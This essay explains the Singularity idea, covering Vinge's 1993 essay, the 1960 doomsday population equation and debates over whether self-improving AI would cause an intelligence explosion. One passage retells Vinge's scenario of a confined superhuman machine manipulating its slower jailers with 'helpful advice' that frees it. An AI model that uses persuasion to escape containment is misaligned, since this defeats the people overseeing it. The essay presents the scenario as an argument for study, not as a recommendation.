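# The Singularity and its links to simulation and the digital enhancement of human life

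## What people mean by the Singularity

The Singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which technology would change too fast for people to understand or control. Most writers who expect it think it will be caused by minds more intelligent than any human, which would take over the work of invention. These minds might be computers, people with altered brains, people linked directly to computers, or computer models of people, so discussions of the Singularity have long overlapped with discussions of human enhancement and simulated minds. The word has also acquired several meanings, and two people who disagree about whether the Singularity is near may be thinking of different events.

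### From von Neumann to Vinge

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created game theory and did early work on computers, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of their conversation, though later writers tend to print it as von Neumann's own words. It gives no date or mechanism, and it comes directly after a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its present curiosity about science.

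The idea of history as a curve bending towards the vertical is older still. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) traced it to the American writer Henry Adams. In the 1900s Adams measured progress by coal consumption, drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line, and calculated that the line fell at about 2025. The idea of machines cleverer than people, which was absent from both Adams's curve and Ulam's sentence, came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge later combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. According to Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first wrote about the subject in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*.

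### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, established the modern sense of "Singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He claimed that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so he was more specific, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He allowed that the software would probably take many false starts, and he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had well overtaken the brain.

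Vernor Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might "wake up" and surpass us. This route, artificial intelligence, is the only one that leaves people out altogether. Large computer networks, together with their users, might also wake up as a single entity and surpass us. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

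Vinge thought that nobody could see past the Singularity, partly because change would come so fast. Minds smarter than ours would speed up technical progress, and they would also build still smarter minds, each in less time than the last. He compared this with the earlier step from animals to humans. Animals, for the most part, adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would be to us what we are to the lower animals, and developments that people had thought were a million years away would probably come in the next century.

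But a mind can also differ from ours in kind. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better sort. He wondered whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. If not, we are in the dog's position relative to a strongly superhuman mind, and our forecasts of what it will do are worth little. He saw signs of this problem among his fellow novelists, who met "an opaque wall across the future" when they extrapolated as carefully as they could.

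All of this rests on analogy, as Vinge admitted, and he did not hold to it strictly. Although the world after the Singularity was supposed to lie behind an opaque wall, he forecast later in the same essay that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and would copy and merge pieces of themselves.

Vinge did not think anyone could stop the Singularity if it was possible at all. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military edge, so a government that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be confined. If you were locked in your house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. But he also considered how the Singularity might never come. If single neurons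 compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever become aware.

Vinge devoted much of the essay to human enhancement. He used the term Intelligence Amplification for ways of making people smarter with computers, and he thought this very likely a much easier route than pure AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Some forms needed no surgery. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers, and he suspected that the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He wrote that a direct brain connection of 100 bits per second would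 already be of great use to stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if someone could place an enormous web of electrodes there very precisely. He had hoped to find that enhancement was clearly safer than AI, but he conceded that he had not, because people carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition and a machine built from scratch might be gentler.

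Twelve years later, in notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained why he chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. "Less knowable" is a milder claim than the opaque wall. He also left open how long the transition would take, from years down to fewer than 100 hours.

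### Doubling times

In 1993, Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway". In ordinary speech, "exponential" means little more than "very fast", but many arguments about the Singularity depend on its exact meaning. That meaning is easiest to understand through doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large. For example, three quantities might all start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10.

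| Growth | Reaches 2 | Reaches 4 | Reaches 8 | Reaches 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | year 10 | year 30 | year 70 | year 150 |
| Exponential | year 10 | year 20 | year 30 | year 40 |
| Hyperbolic | year 10 | year 15 | year 17.5 | year 18.75 |

The linear quantity grows by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The exponential quantity grows in proportion to its size, like savings at compound interest, so its doubling time stays constant. Each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before, and the intervals of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 years and so on never add up to more than 20. The hyperbolic quantity passes 1,000 about a week before year 20, the exponential one at about year 100, and the linear one after about 10,000 years. At year 20, the hyperbolic formula has no finite value. A mathematical singularity in a growth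 model is a date at which the quantity goes to infinity. This property of an equation is distinct from the Singularity with a capital S, which is a supposed event in history.

Whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on the measure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad pointed out that each year's gain is larger than the last in absolute terms but the same in percentage terms. Exponential growth can also be slow, since at 2 percent a year a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years.

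Almost nobody expects a real quantity to reach infinity. In a Princeton CITP blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that a literal singularity needs doubling times that shrink to zero. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Toby Ord (2026) summarises in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found that over about a million years of human history the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, so Felten went too far in adding that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Felten's point about infinity is stronger, but Ord, who studies the risks of AI at Oxford, replies that a hyperbolic model may fit a long stretch of growth very well and still fail before it reaches infinity, much as an exponential model of an animal population fails once the animals run out of room. Something outside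 the equation must therefore have taken over by the date at which the equation goes to infinity.

### Three meanings still in use

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) identified nine published meanings of the term and noted that Vinge's essay alone mixes several of them. He found three main groups, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already described as rival schools: the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change. Eden and colleagues found two ideas common to every account, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. Building on their work, Thorstad posed three questions that help to tell the schools apart: which quantity grows, how its growth accelerates, and what break in history follows.

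For those who expect an intelligence explosion, the quantity that grows is the intelligence of machines. Its growth accelerates, they argue, because intelligence produces better technology, and once that technology includes better minds, those minds can produce still better ones. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. The break comes when machines become far more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad quotes, had in mind a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. One problem with this version is that researchers have no agreed unit in which a machine could be a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Thorstad mainly disputes the growth claims and accepts the notion of general intelligence only for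 the sake of argument.

The event-horizon meaning is named after the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Here too intelligence grows, in machines or in enhanced people, but how it grows matters little, because one clear step past the human level would be enough to stop us from predicting what comes next. Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The same example counts against the strong form of the claim, because a spectator who cannot guess one of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win.

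Accelerating change is the broadest of the three. It concerns technology as a whole, measured by such things as computations per second per dollar or total economic output. Technology improves along a smooth, usually exponential curve because each generation of tools helps to make the next, and people use it to improve their own bodies and minds. The best-known advocate of this view is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts that people will merge with machines. This forecast changes the emphasis of Vinge's account more than it adds to it, since two of Vinge's four routes already involved the human brain. *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn's (2026) article for *Fortune*, nonetheless describes the merger as Kurzweil's addition.

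It is hard to say where accelerating change would produce a break, because a curve with a constant doubling time has no special point and any stretch looks like any other at a different scale. In the reconstruction by Eden and colleagues, advocates therefore argue that technological progress has long been accelerating, that it will keep accelerating for at least several more decades, and that the accumulated change will then radically transform bodies, minds and economies. Critics such as Theodore Modis dispute the second claim, arguing that periods of apparent acceleration always level off.

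A cautious person can accept a modest version of all three views. Yudkowsky observed that they support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. If smarter minds speed up everything they work on, nobody can predict the technology of 2099 by extending today's trend. Nor can anyone extend the trend past the arrival of such minds if what they will do is unforeseeable.

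### Three meanings of "simulation"

"Simulation" also has more than one meaning. Sometimes it means a computer model of a brain. A whole-brain emulation, if anyone ever builds one, would model a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce what that brain does. Uploading would mean using such an emulation to move or copy a person to a computer. Some advocates of the Singularity see a happy ending in which machines become capable enough, in Thorstad's summary, to upload copies of every living human being. Eden and colleagues asked their contributors, among other things, how finely one would have to model the brain and what, if anything, the model would experience.

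At other times, "simulation" means a computer-generated world that somebody could live in. The resident might be an upload, or an ordinary person with a headset or an implant, who keeps a biological brain and can leave. Artificial worlds and brain emulation don't require each other, since an emulated brain could instead control a robot in the physical world.

Some people also hypothesise that our own world is a simulation and that we are part of it. The best-known source of this hypothesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Brain models and artificial worlds are things people may or may not build in the future, whereas this is a claim about where we are now. It could be true even if our own civilisation never built either, but somebody else would have had to build both a world and the minds in it. Vinge described a 1992 workshop on thinking machines where the participants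 generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than living tissue. Uploading and the simulation hypothesis both depend on that assumption, but an artificial world for visitors with biological brains does not.

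## The 1960 equation that put infinite population at 13 November 2026

The date of one well-known mathematical singularity has already passed. In *Doomsday*, a short paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual population in October 2026 at around 8.3 billion.

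Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His paper, which was not about intelligent machines, contained a feedback loop, an equation that closely fit a long run of data, and a predicted date. Sixty-six years of later data have now tested all three.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

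Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply while there is room, then compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate well. Such creatures play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is another's loss.

People, however, can communicate and form coalitions. If the links between them become strong enough, the whole population acts like a single player in a two-player game against nature. Each extra member may then make the coalition more effective, so a larger population could live better and grow by a higher percentage each year. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" cites the growth of cities and mass communication as signs of this. The paper offers the idea tentatively and relies on data to estimate how strongly the growth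 rate rises with population.

### From the equation to a date

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and threw out those that seemed to be copies of one another. The best fit had the growth rate rising almost exactly in proportion to the population. In its simplest form, with N for the number of people and k for a constant, the equation is

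dN/dt = kN²

Dividing both sides by N² turns this into a statement about 1/N, which falls by the same amount every year:

d(1/N)/dt = −k

If the population starts at N₀, then after t years

1/N = 1/N₀ − kt

The right-hand side reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, when t = 1/(kN₀). Since kN₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. A population growing by 1.5 percent a year in 1960 would therefore become infinite after 1/0.015, or about 67 years, in 2027. With steady exponential growth at 1.5 percent, the 3 billion people of 1960 would instead have become about 8 billion by 2027, which is close to what happened.

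The formula that the authors fitted, with t now standing for the calendar year, was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The equation missed the historical estimates by about 7 percent on average. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the fit allowed for anything from 2021 to 2032. The figure 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, but the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen made both points to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The margin reflects how far the scatter in the old population estimates could shift the date, but it doesn't allow for the law of growth itself ceasing to hold.

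"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also runs the formula backwards. The formula implies a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper attributes this to its assumption about communication, which loses its meaning in the very distant past. It expresses more confidence about the future, claiming to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

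### How the forecast fared

The formula's figures are easy to work out and compare with the real ones.

| Year | Population by the formula | Real population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1995 | 5.8 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The formula matched the real population in 1995, thirty-five years after publication, only because the two curves crossed. Real population had run ahead of the formula since 1960, but by 1995 the formula's growth rate had climbed to about 3 percent a year, about twice the real rate. Within a few years the formula's figure was far too high, so the prediction can be judged without waiting for its margin of error to run out in 2032.

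In October 2026 *Science* published Javier Birchenall's reflection on the forecast, which dated its problems to well before the 1990s. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reported that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. Yet the hyperbolic formula did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional demographic forecasts, which kept coming out too low. A population total is the result of all past growth, so it can stay near a curve for decades after the reason for the curve has gone, whereas the growth rate would have shown the problem sooner.

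The reason was fertility. In the authors' loop, cooperation improves living conditions, and better conditions produce more people. From the 1960s, the second half of the loop failed in one country after another as people grew richer and better educated and chose to have fewer children. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026). *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (IFLScience, 2026) reported that fertility may already have fallen below the level that keeps a population constant, though the United Nations does not expect that until about 2050.

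Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for smaller families. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) notes that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. In most of the world, it fell without anything like the central control that "peoplo-stat" suggests.

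It is doubtful that von Foerster was making a real prediction. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in infinite population and was using the equation as a warning. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) complained that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and recalled that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system like humanity will keep following the same law. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, was less sure. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) pointed out that von Foerster always presented the prediction as serious in public. He wrote spirited replies to the article's critics, and even drafted a withering answer to one letter before learning that the letter was itself a joke. Whatever he intended,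 the fit was serious work, and other people have taken it seriously since.

### A second fit, with a peak in 2030

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, against time, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line heading for zero. The points from about 1700 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, a few years after the original date. After 2000, the points bend away from the line.

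Before 1700, population figures follow a different and much slower curve. Yakovenko found that growth became about four times faster around 1693, which he attributed to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the 1960 paper was wrong to draw a single curve through two thousand years. Other figures also suggest that a single curve doesn't fit. The 1960 formula implies about 95 million people in the year 1, whereas the economist Brad DeLong estimated 170 million (DeLong (1998)).

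Yakovenko then replaced the infinity with a rounded peak. Near 2030 his curve is approximately

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 makes little difference and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s.

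This part of the analysis is much weaker than the first. Yakovenko's formula no longer predicts an infinite population, but the decline it predicts is still an extrapolation, since the data so far show only that growth slowed after 2000. The peak falls in 2030 because he chose a formula that is symmetrical about the old singularity date, a technique he borrowed from quantum physics. After the peak, the population would fall by about 75 million people a year on average, far faster than low birth rates alone could cause, because most people already born will live for decades. The world may also have already passed his maximum, which DeGeurin put at around 8.3 billion, though the World Bank figures Yakovenko used run slightly lower than the United Nations ones.

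### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

Von Foerster wrote of coalitions but left it vague how extra people raise the growth rate. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a clearer mechanism by joining two ideas, which Collins (2013) explains simply in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. The first is that more people have more ideas, and an idea, unlike a loaf of bread, can serve everyone at once. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that when most people live near subsistence, better technology does not make them richer for long, because they have more surviving children until the extra food is gone.

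Together these ideas give von Foerster's equation. If technology improves at a rate gN, where g is a constant and N is the number of people who might think of an improvement, and population rises in step with technology, then population also grows at the rate gN, so dN/dt = gN². Kremer expected this to hold "over most of history", but not for ever. As well as fitting a curve, he compared societies that had no way to share technology, and found that those with larger populations at the start went on to have faster technological change and population growth.

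That comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than any fit to a world total, because other curves can pass through the same points. The long historical series is weaker evidence. TechSpot reported that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth. Recent decades cover little of the timeline but count heavily because they contain the largest populations. The oldest figures are estimates based on thin archaeological evidence and on assumptions about technology and land use, and those assumptions may build in some of the connection that Kremer was trying to test.

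### Could AI restore the loop?

The writer Scott Alexander applied this history to the Singularity in an essay he labelled very speculative. He argued that for most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, a pattern that pointed to infinite output early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. His explanation is that growth depends on new technology, and technology depends on people. More wealth used to mean more food, more people and so more inventors. Once families stopped growing with income, wealth went instead into machines such as tractors, which can do a labourer's work but can't invent new technology.

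AI might restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. If money can buy computers that do research, a richer world can have more researchers without people having more children. Alexander thought this could bring back hyperbolic growth even if the AIs were not much smarter than people, at least until another bottleneck appeared.

Timing is a problem for Alexander's explanation of the slowdown. Children not born in the late 1960s would not have been inventing anything until about 1990, so their absence cannot explain a slowdown that began around 1960. His partial answer was that most inventions came from a few rich countries whose populations levelled off earlier. He also conceded that a growing share of people became researchers, which should have made up for some of the loss, and that new discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If this growing difficulty was the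 main cause of the slowdown, adding artificial researchers would help less than he hoped.

His suggestion about AI does not depend on his being right about 1960. The population loop broke because people decided to have fewer children, and population could never have become infinite anyway, since a pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes many years to become an inventor. Copies of a computer program have neither limit, though they do need chips and electricity. The failure of the 1960 forecast is therefore a good reason to distrust dates predicted by extending a fitted curve, including a curve of AI progress, but it is little evidence about whether AI could speed up its own development. That depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Thorstad doubts it would help enough, and researchers use mathematical models of AI development to try to estimate the effect.

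## The argument that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion

The usual argument that each improvement in AI would lead to more goes back to a paragraph I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

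Good's definition guarantees only the first step. A machine that outdoes every human designer can design a better machine than people could build. If people built the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. Further steps depend on conditions that Good does not state in the passage. Each new machine must be a better designer than the last, by a margin that does not shrink. There must be room for improvement above the human level. Greater intelligence must also be able to speed up the work, which is doubtful where designers have to wait for experiments, chip factories and power stations. Finally, somebody, human or machine, must want to continue.

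In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel interpret Good as mainly concerned with how the explosion would begin, with a machine of human-level intelligence soon becoming one well above it, and much less with how far or how fast it would go afterwards. This modest claim requires the gains from each step to hold up for only a few steps, and much of the later dispute is about how many steps are likely.

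### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" to mean one that surpasses the most intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse.

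1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

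He had two arguments for equivalence. The first was that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate any machine. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight ought to manage it faster. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at over one-half.

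Whether people can extend the first human-level AI into a more intelligent one depends on how they make it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody can easily improve the method to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a good one. But programmers can almost always improve a program, and Chalmers expected that learning algorithms and artificial evolution could be improved too.

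The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability at it. He argued that learning algorithms often reach a plateau, and that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and images without improving deep learning itself. His example is dated, because current AI systems, unlike speech recognisers, do a fair amount of AI research. The distinction is still a good one, and it matters most for amplification.

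Suppose that people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If a 10 percent increase in a designer's intelligence always leads to a 10 percent increase in the intelligence of the best machine it can build, this machine can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on without end. This assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis does not have to hold for every kind of machine, or forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10 percent gains are enough to reach it.

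### When gains compound and when they fade

Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. Beyond some point, a 10 percent gain in intelligence might yield a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table compares this case with steady gains and with a third case, in which the gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number, giving 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent in the first four generations. Intelligence starts at 1 in each case.

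| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain is 10% divided by generation number | Gain halves every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

With halving gains, intelligence never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point, however many generations follow:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

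With steady gains, intelligence has no upper limit. It has no upper limit in the third case either, but it takes more than 600 generations to double and would take about 60 billion billion generations to rise a hundredfold. Self-improvement could therefore continue forever without causing an intelligence explosion.

The table leaves out time. If each generation takes a year, steady gains of 10 percent are ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling about every seven years. For growth to be faster, the generations must get shorter. Chalmers credited the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the idea of a "speed explosion", in which AIs that design computers double computer speed in two years, then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. This growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after four years. Ord found that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only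 if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, so this outcome is harder to achieve than many models suggest.

### What Chalmers thought might prevent it

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were probably the most serious reason intelligence might fail to amplify itself. He was less worried that people might already be near the highest possible intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. He also saw no particular reason to think that people are just short of the ability to start the process.

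Machines might also become ever better at designing machines without improving at anything else that matters. To examine this possibility, Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs only two abilities. The first, perhaps programming, is one that machines can use to create machines that are better at it. The second, perhaps some kind of reasoning, is one that people care about and that improves when the first does. This version holds even if general intelligence does not exist, but it leaves open which abilities would improve. Skill at programming may have little to do with wisdom or with making peace, although a very good designer might be able to build other machines with the skills it lacks.

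Finally, the ability to create more intelligent machines might exist but not be used. War or a shortage of energy could interrupt the work, and governments could ban it. Machines more intelligent than humans might realise that creating successors was not in their own interests. Chalmers considered a lack of will the most likely obstacle. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they generally agreed that their government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then develop such machines first.

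### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad concentrates on amplification. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he considers many generations of accelerating growth so unusual that the claim starts with a low probability. He therefore asks its advocates for strong evidence that it will happen, not only that it could. This demand is fair for anyone who predicts a rise of several orders of magnitude, but it has less force against someone who predicts a few quick rounds of improvement.

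He also has evidence that research tends to get harder. He compares it to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are warier and swim deeper. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. Stricter safety rules probably explain some of the fall in new drugs, but they cannot explain the slower growth in crop yields.

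The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that this doubling now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad concedes that artificial researchers might cope better with the growing amount of knowledge each newcomer must master, but the easy discoveries would still have been made already.

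However, chips kept improving exponentially throughout this period because research effort rose fast enough to make up for its falling productivity, as Bloom and colleagues explain. Research effort grew eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, which means that each doubling of chip density took about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. Companies had to find those people in a slowly growing population. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling might supply up to twice as many of them, far more than the 15 percent increase needed for the next doubling.

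Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, made a similar argument about the whole economy. They accepted that ideas get harder to find, and used Bloom and colleagues' estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent. They assumed, much as Scott Alexander did, that money could buy artificial workers as well as machines. Doubling both would double output with existing technology, and the extra research would raise productivity by about a quarter, so output would rise to about two and a half times its earlier level. That output would pay for still more workers and machines, and growth would keep accelerating. The result holds as long as doubling the workers and machines without new technology raises output by more than about 60 percent.

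Diminishing returns to research are therefore compatible with explosive growth, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find cannot by itself rule out an explosion. But Erdil and Besiroglu were writing about economic output, which could grow explosively with many machines no cleverer than people. They thought widespread automation, followed by growth of more than 30 percent a year, was about as likely as not by the end of the century.

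Both calculations treat extra copies of an AI system as extra researchers. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought make a similar assumption in *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent critics. When Kirk-Giannini shared the paper online, a reader objected that identical copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini answered with the example of an imaginary engineer named Ava. He argued that a laboratory that could duplicate her would get more good work from the copies than from new recruits, because the copies could retrain, whereas each round of hiring would reach weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini's answer is convincing for routine engineering but weaker for research that depends on disagreement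 between people.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A part of a process that resists improvement can limit how much the whole improves. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be reduced, the program will never run more than ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time at all. Thorstad expects something similar in AI research. Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and he finds it implausible that engineers could make every one of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

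An economy has one advantage over a program here, because people can move resources to wherever work is stuck. Erdil and Besiroglu considered a case in which machines take over 90 percent of tasks and do them almost without limit, freeing all other workers and resources for the remaining tenth. Under a fairly pessimistic estimate of how well doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another, output then rises a hundredfold. Even with no such substitution, their formula gives a tenfold rise. They judged this the least robust of their arguments, partly because they calculated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The rise would also happen only once, so the argument supports a large jump in output better than endless acceleration.

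Physical limits are more certain than bottlenecks, but it is harder to say when they would begin to matter. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Fitting in more of them creates heat problems, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics would eventually stop any explosion, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the limit. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite such limits seldom work out how much growth they would allow. A limit a thousand times above the human level would rule out unlimited growth but still allow nearly everything that Good's readers hope for or fear.

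### More computing power, but how much more intelligence?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than hardware improves. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling rose only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

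This is strong evidence that computing power is a poor measure of intelligence. It is weaker evidence that intelligence itself has grown slowly, because that depends on the scale. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, where a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player can expect to score ten times as much as the weaker one. Someone who gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold each decade. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He asked for a measure that agrees with our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

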